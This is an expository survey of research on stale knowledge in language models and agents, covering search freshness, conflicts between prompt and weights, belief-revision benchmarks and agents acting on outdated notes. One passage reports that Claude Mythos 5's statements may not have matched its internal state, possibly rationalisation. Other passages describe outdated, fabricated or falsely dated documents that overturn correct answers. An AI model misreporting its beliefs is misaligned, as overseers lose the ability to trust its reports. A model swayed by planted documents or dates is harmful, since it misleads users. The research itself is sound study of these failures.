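Outdated pages can stay online, so a search for the firm's chief executive may return pages from both before and after the change. The search service may also have an old copy of a page that its owner has since corrected. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up test pages, asked AI search services about them, changed the pages and asked again. OpenAI's service started giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's kept giving outdated ones for a day or more.

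Chen and colleagues also asked for public figures that only rise, such as the number of the latest block in the Ethereum blockchain. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Website owners can specify how long a service may reuse a saved copy of a page, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI largely ignored these instructions. Even after OpenAI's service had downloaded the new version of a page, about 60% of its follow-up answers were outdated.

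A delay of eleven hours hardly matters for most changes of chief executive, though it could for a product recall. Outdated pages that stay online for years are a bigger problem. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that an outdated document can overturn an answer that a model gets right without retrieval. Across open models and questions on law, software and policy, this happened to between 17% and 91% of correct answers. When the researchers replaced each outdated document with a current one on 87 medical questions, no correct answer became wrong, so the harm came from the age of the documents rather than from retrieval itself.

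Search still helps overall. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Search raised accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 34.0% to 64.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When these two models still failed, the main cause was conflicting information among the pages they found.

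To see which material did the damage, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini fixed sets of pages:

| Pages in the prompt | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the pages with the right answer | 70.8 |
| Outdated pages added | 64.6 |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question added | 55.6 |
| The same mixture, plus fabricated pages and old pages with new dates | 43.1 |
| The same pages as in the row above, without web addresses | 34.0 |

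Outdated pages alone did fairly little harm because their dates were accurate and the newest page was usually right. Preferring the newest page stops working when that page is about something else. For instance, a May article about the new head of the firm's French subsidiary is more recent than the announcement about Ben. The strategy also depends on accurate dates, and swapping the timestamps between correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points.

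### When a model decides to search

A current web page can't help if the model answers from its weights instead of searching. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude decides when to search. It searches when a question involves recent events, prices, or people or organisations that may have changed, and answers directly from knowledge it treats as stable. Developers can use the system prompt to make it search more or less often.

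Models differ widely in how often they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user messages to four models. GPT-5.3 ran searches for 14% of the messages, DeepSeek V4 Flash for 58%, Grok 4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%.

Searching did not always make answers more accurate. Amani and colleagues reran the messages for which each model had chosen to search, this time with search turned off. A judge model rated the factual accuracy of the answers on a scale up to 5. Without search, GPT-5.3's rating fell from 3.50 to 2.81, but Claude's rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41.

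Instructions explain only part of the difference in how often the models search. Giving OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3 reduced the number of messages it searched for from 634 to 478. Giving GPT-5.3 o4-mini's instructions raised its number from 140 to only 169.

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested models on 200 questions about news from November 2025 and 200 about widely known facts. The models had probably finished training before the news appeared. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on over 90% of the news questions and on 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on only about 20% of the news questions, although 38 of its 39 searches led to a correct answer.

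Some of this success comes from the wording of the questions. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", which a question like "Who signs the firm's contracts?" lacks. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well a model acts on gaps in its knowledge, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a cue, but 0.57 to 0.58 on those without.

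Stale beliefs are even harder to handle, because the model already has an answer and may be confident in it. Elbadry and colleagues tested small models that sometimes named someone who had left a post before the training cutoff. A rule that searched only when a model's uncertainty was in the top fifth would have missed 55% of these errors. They built a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to decide when to retrieve text. When each method could retrieve text for a fifth of the questions, the classifier caught 66% of the stale errors on average, compared with 34% for the best existing method of deciding when to retrieve.

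A developer without access to a model's internals could instead require a search for every question about office holders, prices or software versions. This rule would be crude, but it wouldn't depend on the model's uncertainty about its answer. However, searching can also lead to wrong answers. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that correctly decline an unanswerable question without search, but may answer it wrongly after reading irrelevant results.

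Sometimes a date in the prompt is enough to recover the newer fact. Hossain and colleagues found that this worked in 61–81% of cases where the model's weights contained the newer fact but favoured the older one. A model that neither searches nor knows the newer fact can warn the user that its answer may be outdated. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes an instruction for Claude Opus 4.7 to do this on matters such as elected officials.

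### A revised store and unrevised weights

A well-kept store closely resembles a belief base, and a person can change one claim in it without disturbing the rest. Contraction is awkward with weights but simple here, because somebody can delete a note that turns out to come from a fraudulent source. Adding a note about Ben leaves every other note intact, as vacuity requires. This remains true after ten thousand additions, whereas later edits to a model's weights can damage earlier ones.

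The success postulate is harder to satisfy. The note about Ben affects an answer only if the model searches, the search finds the note, and the reader model uses it over older notes and what its weights contain. Extensionality also fails, because shortening a name or leaving out the word "recent" can change the result.

The store also doesn't satisfy closure. It may contain the rule that the chief executive signs contracts and the news that Ben is now chief executive without containing "Ben signs contracts". The reader has to retrieve both and draw the conclusion. Replacing the note about Ana's post won't remove an old note that reads "Ana signs contracts" unless the store tracks which notes depend on which.

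The model's weights still make it more likely to name Ana as chief executive. Deleting every note about her from the store wouldn't change that, and it would remove the dated evidence that she no longer has the job. The assistant may treat Ben as chief executive for months because search keeps returning his name. If search then fails for an afternoon, the assistant may send a contract to Ana.

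## Whether a model revises its conclusions when it reads new evidence

A search can put the news of Ben's appointment into the prompt while the model's weights still favour Ana, so the model may give either answer. If it accepts that Ben has the job, it also has to work out which of its other conclusions should change.

### When the prompt contradicts the weights

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. Each model answered once from its weights alone and once with a document in the prompt. Some documents gave the right answer, and in others the researchers had changed it slightly or greatly.

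GPT-4o, for example, gave the maximum daily dose of one drug as 20 milligrams, when the reference answer was 30. It changed its answer to 30 when it was given a document with that figure, but it also changed its answer to 45 when the document contained that false figure. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300, it still answered 20.

The table shows results for four of the models, in percent. It covers only cases where either the model's own answer or the document's answer was right, but not both. The last column averages the other two.

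| Model | Kept its own answer when only that was right | Took the document's answer when only that was right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 90.1 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 86.0 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 90.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 79.3 | 50.1 |

A program that always copied the document would average 50%, and Llama 3 did no better. These models are now old, and their exact rates matter less than two tendencies. Models adopted the document's answer more often when they were less confident in their own, and when the two answers were closer together.

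Both tendencies help a model ignore misprints, but they can also keep it from correcting stale beliefs. A model can be very confident of an answer that was right until last month, and a real change can be large. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a 2026 keynote text, describes experiments in which how changeable a fact was best predicted whether a model would resist the prompt. The fact's popularity was a weaker predictor. Models may therefore be hardest to persuade about the facts that most often need updating.

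Earlier studies disagreed widely about how often models follow a passage that contradicts their training. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in a passage and found that models kept their trained answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later gave models fluent passages arguing for the new answer, and the models followed the prompt 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes this gap to the quality of the evidence. The quantity of evidence also matters. In another study the paper cites, models given 50 to 100 passages answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time.

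Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran a much broader test on 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. Their basic prompt named the wrong capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked what the capital was. They built 47,299 of these prompts, covering 218 countries, and added smaller sets on subjects such as company founders and book authors.

Larger models tended to keep their trained answers more often, but other factors could easily outweigh size:

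- Post-training raised reliance on memory by 20.9 percentage points on average in one version of Ministral 3 and lowered it by 12.7 points in Qwen3.
- Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the prompt more, by a median of 19 points.
- Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells raised the share of prompt-following answers from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, but lowered it by up to 38.8 points in the Ministral family.
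- Changing only the wording of the question shifted reliance on memory by as much as 95 points in Qwen3-14B.

So it makes little sense to classify models by whether they rely on memory or on the prompt. The result about fluent passages suggests a simple precaution. A stored note explaining that the board appointed Ben on 1 March, and what Ana did next, should change a model's answer more reliably than the bare sentence "Ben is chief executive". This is an inference, though, because Fouilhé and colleagues tested false claims.

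More recent commercial models can also defer to the prompt when they should rely on their own knowledge. In a study that *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible material that contradicted that knowledge.

### Denying things that really happened

The opposite error has drawn more public attention. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The version WIRED used had a training cutoff in September 2024. Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that sensational claims about it probably came from misinformation. Marcus points out in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted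 with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make this mistake.

WIRED called the wrong answers expected behaviour for models with old training data. CJR disagreed, because its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, two days after the attack, and got a correct answer based on a web search. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in those two days. CJR calls it a product defect that ChatGPT searched on one occasion and not on the other.

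That seems right, but failing to search doesn't explain why the answer was a flat denial. A model's training text contains no report of an event after the cutoff, whether or not the event took place. In terms of Bayes' rule,

P(no report in training | it happened) = P(no report in training | it didn't happen) = 1.

The missing report is equally likely whether or not the event happened (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it shouldn't change the model's probability. The model may still think a surprise military raid is unlikely, since most such claims turn out to be false. But without a search, it can justify saying only that it has no record of the event and can't tell whether it happened.

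In WIRED's test the chatbots had only a question to go on, but the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed Google's Gemini 3 news articles and images from 2025 when it insisted that the year was 2024. The model dismissed them as fabricated and accused him of trying to trick it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had no internet connection at first and accepted the date once it could look things up. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a model may give much more weight to its own search results than to material from a user, perhaps because a user could have invented that material.

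Developers try to prevent such denials with instructions. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the model its cutoff date and instructs it not to confirm or deny later claims that it can't check by searching. The notice about Anthropic's suspended models, which Willison quotes, instructs Claude Opus 5 to confirm the events if asked and to look for newer information. Claude can thus suspend judgement about news it can't check and still accept an account from a source its developer vouches for.

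A false belief that comes from the prompt can be as hard to correct as one from training. In several cybersecurity exercises, Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 clearly described the evidence it then saw as real at only 1% of its steps. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence one piece at a time judged 79% of it to be real.

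An internal research model showed a smaller gap, 31% against 66%, while it was weighing the question. At one point its reasoning included the possibility that a date in June 2026 meant it was inside a "future-dated" replica of the internet.

Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the evidence, but the history in its prompt changed its interpretation. Anthropic also found weak signs that the model's statements didn't fully match its internal state, so some of this may have been rationalisation rather than sincere error. Either way, a developer can check how a model interprets a surprising piece of evidence by showing it to a fresh copy without the history and seeing whether the two interpretations agree.

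### Scoring models against the AGM postulates

The success postulate requires only that a model accept the new information. *AGM-Bench*, a benchmark from 2026, also tests what should happen to the model's other beliefs. It uses 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios of controlled complexity and checks a model's revisions against six conditions, plus Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision. The seven models tested include OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which both date from early 2025, and far stronger models exist now.

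All seven models mostly satisfied success and consistency, meaning that they accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. But they systematically violated inclusion, which in this benchmark requires minimal change, and preservation, which requires leaving unrelated beliefs unchanged. In the example of the firm, such a model would accept Ben's appointment but also wrongly stop believing that Ana has a board seat.

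Logicians sometimes use "preservation" as another name for vacuity, as *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) mentions, but the benchmark scores the two separately. Its version of preservation is closer to Parikh's condition on unrelated beliefs, so a model could fail this part of the benchmark and still satisfy AGM.

The models did worse when they had to revise repeatedly. They kept information that the scenario had retracted (under-revision) and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect (over-revision). The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models, but their performance fell faster over a series of revisions.

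Even a small risk of disturbing unrelated beliefs adds up quickly over a long conversation. If each revision independently had a 95% chance of leaving an unrelated belief intact, the probability that the belief would still be intact after ten revisions would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

One reason for caution about these results is that the standard for repeated revision is disputed. In a test scenario that follows Darwiche and Pearl's second postulate, a model would lose marks for remembering where Ben lives after a correction about his job, even though remembering it is sensible.

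### Taking back one reason

Another way to test a model is to give it a conclusion with some support, withdraw part of that support, and ask again. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* with ten open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters.

In the simplest task, the model chooses one of three candidates. It must pick the one who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model should choose B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and repeats the question. The model should still choose B, because B has the highest score.

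In the matching case, B has priority but A has the highest score. After the same withdrawal, the answer should change from B to A. With both kinds of case, a model can't do well by always repeating its answer or always changing it.

Before the withdrawal, the models averaged 100% on this task. Afterwards they averaged 93.1% when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Many models dropped a correct answer because one of the two reasons for it had been withdrawn.

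The high figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that ruled out B and took the better of the other two candidates would score 100% on the cases that change and 0% on the cases that don't. Qwen3-14B came close to this pattern, with 100% and 17.1%. Park and colleagues also found that some models' written reasoning did exclude the candidate who had lost priority. But Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.8% and 91.1%, so this isn't true of every model.

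Asking for a short written reason before the answer raised average accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% on questions whose answers did not change, and lowered it only slightly on the others. The researchers also adapted three existing sets of reasoning problems. In bAbI, a model reads reports of people's movements and says where someone is. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises.

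| Task | Before the withdrawal | Should stay | Should stay, with written reason | Should change | Should change, with written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

On bAbI, the pattern reverses when models answer without a written reason. The logic problems are harder to interpret, because the models often had the wrong answer before the change. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, the right answer after a change was always "unknown", so a model that leaned towards "unknown" would score higher in one column and lower in the other. The researchers also made the 500 FOLIO test cases from only 24 originals, by renaming and reordering. The candidate task provides by far the clearest evidence of over-revision.

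Park and colleagues found that instructions helped little. They told five of the models, for example, to keep the previous answer "if it is still supported". Instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy on unchanged answers by an average of 3.2 points across the four tasks, while general advice to be careful and accurate raised it by 1.4 points.

Fine-tuning the same five models on examples with LoRA, separately for each task, worked far better. On the candidate task, accuracy on unchanged answers rose to between 98.8% and 99.9%. On the other tasks, training on the task itself brought average gains of 31.5 to 53.2 points.

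Most of this improvement didn't carry over. Models trained only on the candidate task gained 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter when the answer should stay the same, but lost 3.6 points on FOLIO when it should change. These models may have learned little more than how to choose candidates. A developer could still use this kind of training for a narrow job, such as deciding who may sign a contract.

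It isn't clear how the largest current models would do. Potash put invented records in the prompt, and the results suggest that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 keep related probabilities consistent. They may well handle the candidates easily, but Potash didn't withdraw any evidence.

### Withdrawn text that stays in the prompt

Doyle's truth maintenance system would get the candidate task right every time. Its records might contain these two justifications:

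| Must be in | Must be out | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| B has priority | – | Choose B |
| B has the highest score | Somebody has priority | Choose B |

When the user withdraws B's priority, that node goes out and so does "Somebody has priority". The justification in the top row stops being valid, but the one below it becomes valid, so the program still chooses B. The program excludes the withdrawn premise and works out the conclusion again from what remains, without using its earlier answer.

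When a sentence is withdrawn, it stays in the language model's prompt, followed by the model's earlier answer and an instruction in ordinary English to disregard the sentence. The model has to identify which text the instruction refers to, then reason afresh without that text while still using everything around it. Its design does not guarantee that it will do any of this.

Park and colleagues tried to find out which part of the old conversation mattered by blocking the last input token's attention to different parts of it. On the candidate task, blocking the earlier answer raised accuracy on unchanged answers by only 0.9 points, while blocking the original evidence lowered it by 12.3 points. This suggests the earlier answer isn't what misleads the models, but information from the blocked parts could still have reached the final answer by other routes, and the other tasks showed no consistent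 pattern.

The comparison with Doyle suggests keeping the evidence as separate items in a program outside the model. When an item is withdrawn, the program can delete it along with the model's earlier answer, then ask the question again in a new prompt, so that the model has nothing to disregard. In a longer task, the program must also delete any intermediate conclusions that depended on the withdrawn item, so it needs a record of which conclusions depended on which items.

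### When a model should refuse new information

Many tests of knowledge conflict don't measure whether a model is right. If a model reads that London is the capital of Poland but still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital, it has relied on its memory and answered correctly. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that people want models to accept genuine news but resist false information planted in a prompt.

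Scores for success have the same problem. AGM assumes what Almeida and Casals call "full epistemic deference" to new information, so a high score is desirable only when the source is credible.

The objection is much weaker against the candidate task. The same user states that B has priority and then withdraws the statement, so the model has no competing source to weigh. The typical error in that task was also to change too much, which caution about new information doesn't justify.

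To tell reasonable caution from a failure to revise, a test needs several controls:

- It should check what the model knew beforehand. Some small models in Fouilhé and colleagues' study seemed to trust the prompt about book authors, but when asked without any conflict they couldn't name a single author correctly.
- It should include both wrong documents and wrong memories. A model that ignored every document would get full marks on a test made up only of false ones.
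- It should include conclusions that ought to survive. Park and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, ReviseQA, removed premises only when the answer had to change.
- It should ask in several wordings, because one template can produce almost any result.
- It should give each document a source and a date, and vary them. Otherwise a model has little to go on except how plausible the claim sounds.

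The best model to use depends on how often the documents are right, so even a balanced test can't determine the choice. In Wu and colleagues' study, Claude Opus scored 74.3% and blind copying scored 50% when conflicts where the document was right and conflicts where it was wrong counted equally. If the document were right in 95% of conflicts, blind copying would score 95%, and Claude Opus would score 0.95 × 90.1 + 0.05 × 58.5, or about 88.5%. A model that almost always defers to the document would be the better choice for a carefully checked store, but a bad one for the open web.

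## How outdated beliefs show in what agents do

Asking a model who runs the firm makes clear which of its beliefs may be out of date, but giving it a task usually doesn't. An agent that has to get the office lease signed by Friday must decide whose signature it needs. It may fill in Ana's name because it still believes she is chief executive, without ever saying so, which leaves no statement for anyone to correct. A person can also ignore a wrong answer, but an agent may have already sent the lease by the time anyone looks at its work.

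Outdated beliefs show in agents' behaviour in four main ways:

- The agent acts on an old premise. It sends the lease to Ana because a note from last year names her as chief executive.
- The agent accepts a user's outdated assumption. A user who missed the news asks for a letter from "our chief executive, Ana", and the agent writes it, although it has read about Ben's appointment.
- The agent carries on with a plan after one of the plan's conditions has failed. It looks up the signatory on Monday, Ben takes over on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the agent sends the lease to Ana.
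- The agent says one thing and does another. It names Ben when asked who runs the firm, then sends the lease to Ana.

### Old versions in new code

Programmers build most software on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other people maintain. Public registries list the latest release of each library, so researchers can easily measure how often a coding agent picks an old release.

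Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two coding agents 60 tasks, such as setting up a Python project for heavy numerical computation. No task mentioned a library or a version, and each agent attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs in which it used the expected library, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. The rates varied enormously with the kind of library:

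| Source of the library | Opus 5.5, outdated (%) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, outdated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 100 | 100 |
| Maven (Java) | 20 | 63 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 12 | 8 |
| Go | 10 | 13 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 | 0 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 | 0 |

Both agents mostly install JavaScript and Python libraries with commands that fetch the latest release, so the version numbers the model remembers don't end up in the project. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a programmer's code, has no such command. There both agents wrote version numbers from memory, such as version 4 of a common component whose latest release was 7.0.1. For Java libraries, Opus checked the registry before writing in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek in 14. Each model had the same weights in every row of the table, so its stale beliefs mattered mainly where the agent didn't routinely look up versions.

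An agent that chooses an old release doesn't always have an outdated belief. DeepSeek once looked up a database library, saw that the latest release was 26.7.0, and chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". Both agents sometimes chose an older release on purpose because other code needed it. A lookup can also go wrong. DeepSeek twice consulted a search index that was out of date.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a program can pass all its tests with a poorly chosen dependency version, so the usual benchmarks don't count the choice as an error. The old version may still contain security flaws that a later release fixed. Sharma and colleagues therefore used a program that checked the registry for every version an agent wrote and rejected the old ones. After a rejection, Opus ended up with the latest release in 39 of 42 runs and DeepSeek in 52 of 54.

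Coding agents also have trouble when a project has moved to a new version of a library that breaks its existing code. *Update from Hell* (2026) collected 203 repair tasks of this kind from real projects. The best of ten agent configurations, which used GPT-5.5, completed 49.3% of them. Agents often didn't change the affected code, or left it relying on behaviour that the new version had removed. Instructions to read the library's migration guide, update the affected code and test the changes raised the best configuration's success rate by a relative 15%, to about 57%. This suggests that missing knowledge was part of the problem, though some of the failures must reflect the difficulty of the repairs.

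### Notes that were true when the agent wrote them

An agent's notes can mislead it even if none was ever wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, simulated long series of chats in which an agent verifies and publishes software and other items. In one series, a library passes verification because a model file it uses passes, and the file passes because somebody signed it with a valid key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that the key has been revoked. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent finds its note that the library passed and publishes the library without checking again.

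With ordinary notes, the agent published 62% of the items that should have failed because something they depended on had failed. The rate rose from 55% when that failure was one step away to 71% when it was three or more steps away. When the retrieved notes didn't mention the failed item and the agent decided from memory alone, it published 645 of 657 such items.

This is Doyle's case of a belief that has lost its support, and a more capable model wouldn't solve it. A reader who sees only the note about the library can't tell whether the key is still valid, so the only safe option is to repeat the check. Wang and colleagues reduced the 62% to 0.3% by recording what each result depended on, when the chats stated those dependencies alongside the results.

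An agent can also follow an old note even when its prompt contains the current value. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026), a calendar entry in the prompt puts a meeting in Room B, while an old note puts it in Room A. The largest model tested, Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, never followed a plain outdated note. When the researchers made the note look newer than the calendar entry, the model followed it every time at the most misleading setting. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, went from following the note 19% of the time to 63%.

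A date just one day later than the calendar entry's caused a sharp jump. The larger models read the dates correctly, which seems to have made them more vulnerable to a false one. Trusting the newer of two records is reasonable, but the calendar was the authority on room bookings. Dates in a prompt therefore help only if they show when a fact was true, rather than when a program saved it.

### The cyclist with the broken leg

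People seldom announce that something they said months ago no longer applies. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks about gear. Months later, the user says they broke a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but if the assistant then plans the user's commute, it shouldn't suggest the bike.

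Chao and colleagues built 400 scenarios like this one, covering more than 100 everyday topics. In half the scoring categories, both remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a flat they rented in Portland. In the rest, the new remark is about something else and undermines the old belief indirectly, as the broken leg does. Language models wrote the remarks, and human experts reviewed and edited every scenario. The researchers then placed the two conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

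Each scenario comes with three questions, making 1,200 in all:

- A direct question asks about the old belief: "does the user still commute by cycling?"
- A question with a false premise treats the old belief as true. It might begin "Since the user rides a bike every day" and ask for a maintenance plan.
- A practical request mentions neither remark, but a good response depends on the new one. The user might ask for a commute plan for the week.

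A second model judged whether each response accounted for the change and agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of successful responses.

| Conflict and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | LightMem | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute, direct question | 92.0 | 76.0 | 52.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 |
| Same attribute, false premise | 30.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
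| Same attribute, practical request | 71.0 | 39.0 | 23.5 | 29.0 | 11.0 |
| Indirect, direct question | 69.0 | 42.0 | 21.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Indirect, false premise | 14.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Indirect, practical request | 55.0 | 23.0 | 7.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 8.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the plain models. When both remarks concerned the same attribute, it recognised the change in 92% of cases if asked directly, but it rejected a question built on the old state in only 30%. Every system did badly on questions with false premises. This is a serious problem for agents, because users' requests contain many unchecked assumptions.

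Failed searches can't explain these results for the plain models, since both remarks were always in the prompt. Chao and colleagues examined attention in two Qwen3.5 models and found only a weak link from the new conversation back to the old one, but much clearer links from the question to each conversation. Correct responses tended to go with relatively more attention to the new conversation. If these models don't reconcile the two remarks until a question arrives, the question's wording may affect which remark they use, which would help explain why a false premise causes so many errors. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is only correlational.

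A model can fail to use new evidence even after it has been retrieved. LightMem is a program that stores notes from conversations and retrieves them for GPT-4o-mini. For both direct questions and prompts with false premises, its search returned the new evidence 77.5% of the time. When it did, 56.1% of responses to direct questions and 99.0% of responses to false premises still failed. For practical requests, the search returned the new evidence 67.8% of the time, and 78.6% of the responses in those cases failed.

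Ranking explains only part of this. The old evidence came first for 88.2% of direct questions but for only 25.5% of practical requests, which still mostly failed. Earlier, when LightMem stored the new remark, the three existing notes it looked up included the old evidence in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old notes for an update. CUPMem, a prototype by the same researchers that checks which notes have expired as new ones arrive, scored 68.0% overall with GPT-4o-mini.

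Poikarayil and colleagues saw the same preference for old values in their simpler test. In all 50 answers that went wrong because of an obsolete statement, the model gave the obsolete value.

All 400 scenarios in STALE contain an outdated belief, so the benchmark tests whether models revise their beliefs too little, but not whether they revise them too much. Some of the expected inferences are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives there. The user might instead be on holiday, and a careful person might ask before drawing a conclusion.

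The models are also from early 2026 or earlier. Hu and Ramachandran still cited 55.2% as the best result in September, so the score is weak evidence about the strongest models now in use. Tests in which the facts change while an agent is working give better evidence about newer models.

### When something changes between checking and acting

*Mind the Gap* (2025) applies a term from computer security, time-of-check to time-of-use, to language model agents. An agent reads the state of something in one step and acts on it in a later step, but the state can change in between. The agent then acts on a belief that was correct when it formed it, perhaps a minute earlier.

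Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested this with two kinds of office work. In one, an agent booked a clinic appointment, and the location of the session changed after the agent had seen it. In the other, an agent approved an insurance claim, and the policy limit changed. The correct payment was

payment = min(claim − deductible, current limit).

With a $100 deductible and a $1,000 limit, the payment on a $900 claim is $800. If the limit then falls to $600, the payment should be $600, and an agent that relies on the old limit pays $200 too much.

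The original page stayed available, so the agent could always check it again. Sometimes the final screen also showed the new value. For some clinic bookings, it showed only a reminder with a link to the page. The table shows the number of tasks completed correctly.

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | New value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
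| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | – | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 could use the new location when it saw it, but it followed the link in only one of the 16 clinic bookings with a reminder. In the insurance task, it reopened the policy every time without prompting. The instructions may explain the difference, since the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic instructions contained nothing similar. If so, a developer could prevent many of these errors by adding a sentence about which value counts or by displaying the current value just before the agent commits. The samples are small, and Sonnet 5's improvement was no longer statistically significant after Kadu and colleagues corrected for all the tests in the paper.

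An agent can't recheck everything, so it needs some sense of how quickly facts go out of date. A share price may be useless after a minute, but the radius of the Earth stays the same. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, asked people whether an assistant should look something up again after various lengths of time, and compared their judgements with what models did. Each model's score was the average of how often it checked when people wanted a check and how often it refrained when they didn't, so a model that always checked would score 50%. No model scored above 65%, even when every message showed the time. Without the times, the models did about as well as guessing.

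Agents sometimes carry on with a plan after a clear sign that it has failed. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which a condition such as a price or route changes partway through. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of them. Models often failed by repeating the same action with nearly the same details, such as requesting a blocked route again and again, without checking what had changed. They also mistook new restrictions for technical faults. Stale beliefs explain only part of the low score, because many tasks required difficult replanning even after the agent had noticed the change.

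Stopping after every change would also be a mistake. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to release a dataset that has passed its checks. The dataset's version number goes up if somebody then updates an audit record, which leaves the release safe, but it also goes up if the data fails a new check, which makes the release unsafe.

Zheng and colleagues compared programs that sit between the agent and the database and allow or block the agent's actions. One blocked any action if the record's version number had changed since the agent read it, which blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe. Another tested the conditions that made the action safe, such as whether the data had passed its checks, and blocked none of the safe actions. Neither allowed an unsafe action in the main tests. The program that tested conditions follows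 Doyle's rule, since it withdraws permission only when the reasons for it no longer hold. In five further cases, it allowed an unsafe action because the danger came from a condition nobody had listed, which is the usual weakness of this approach.

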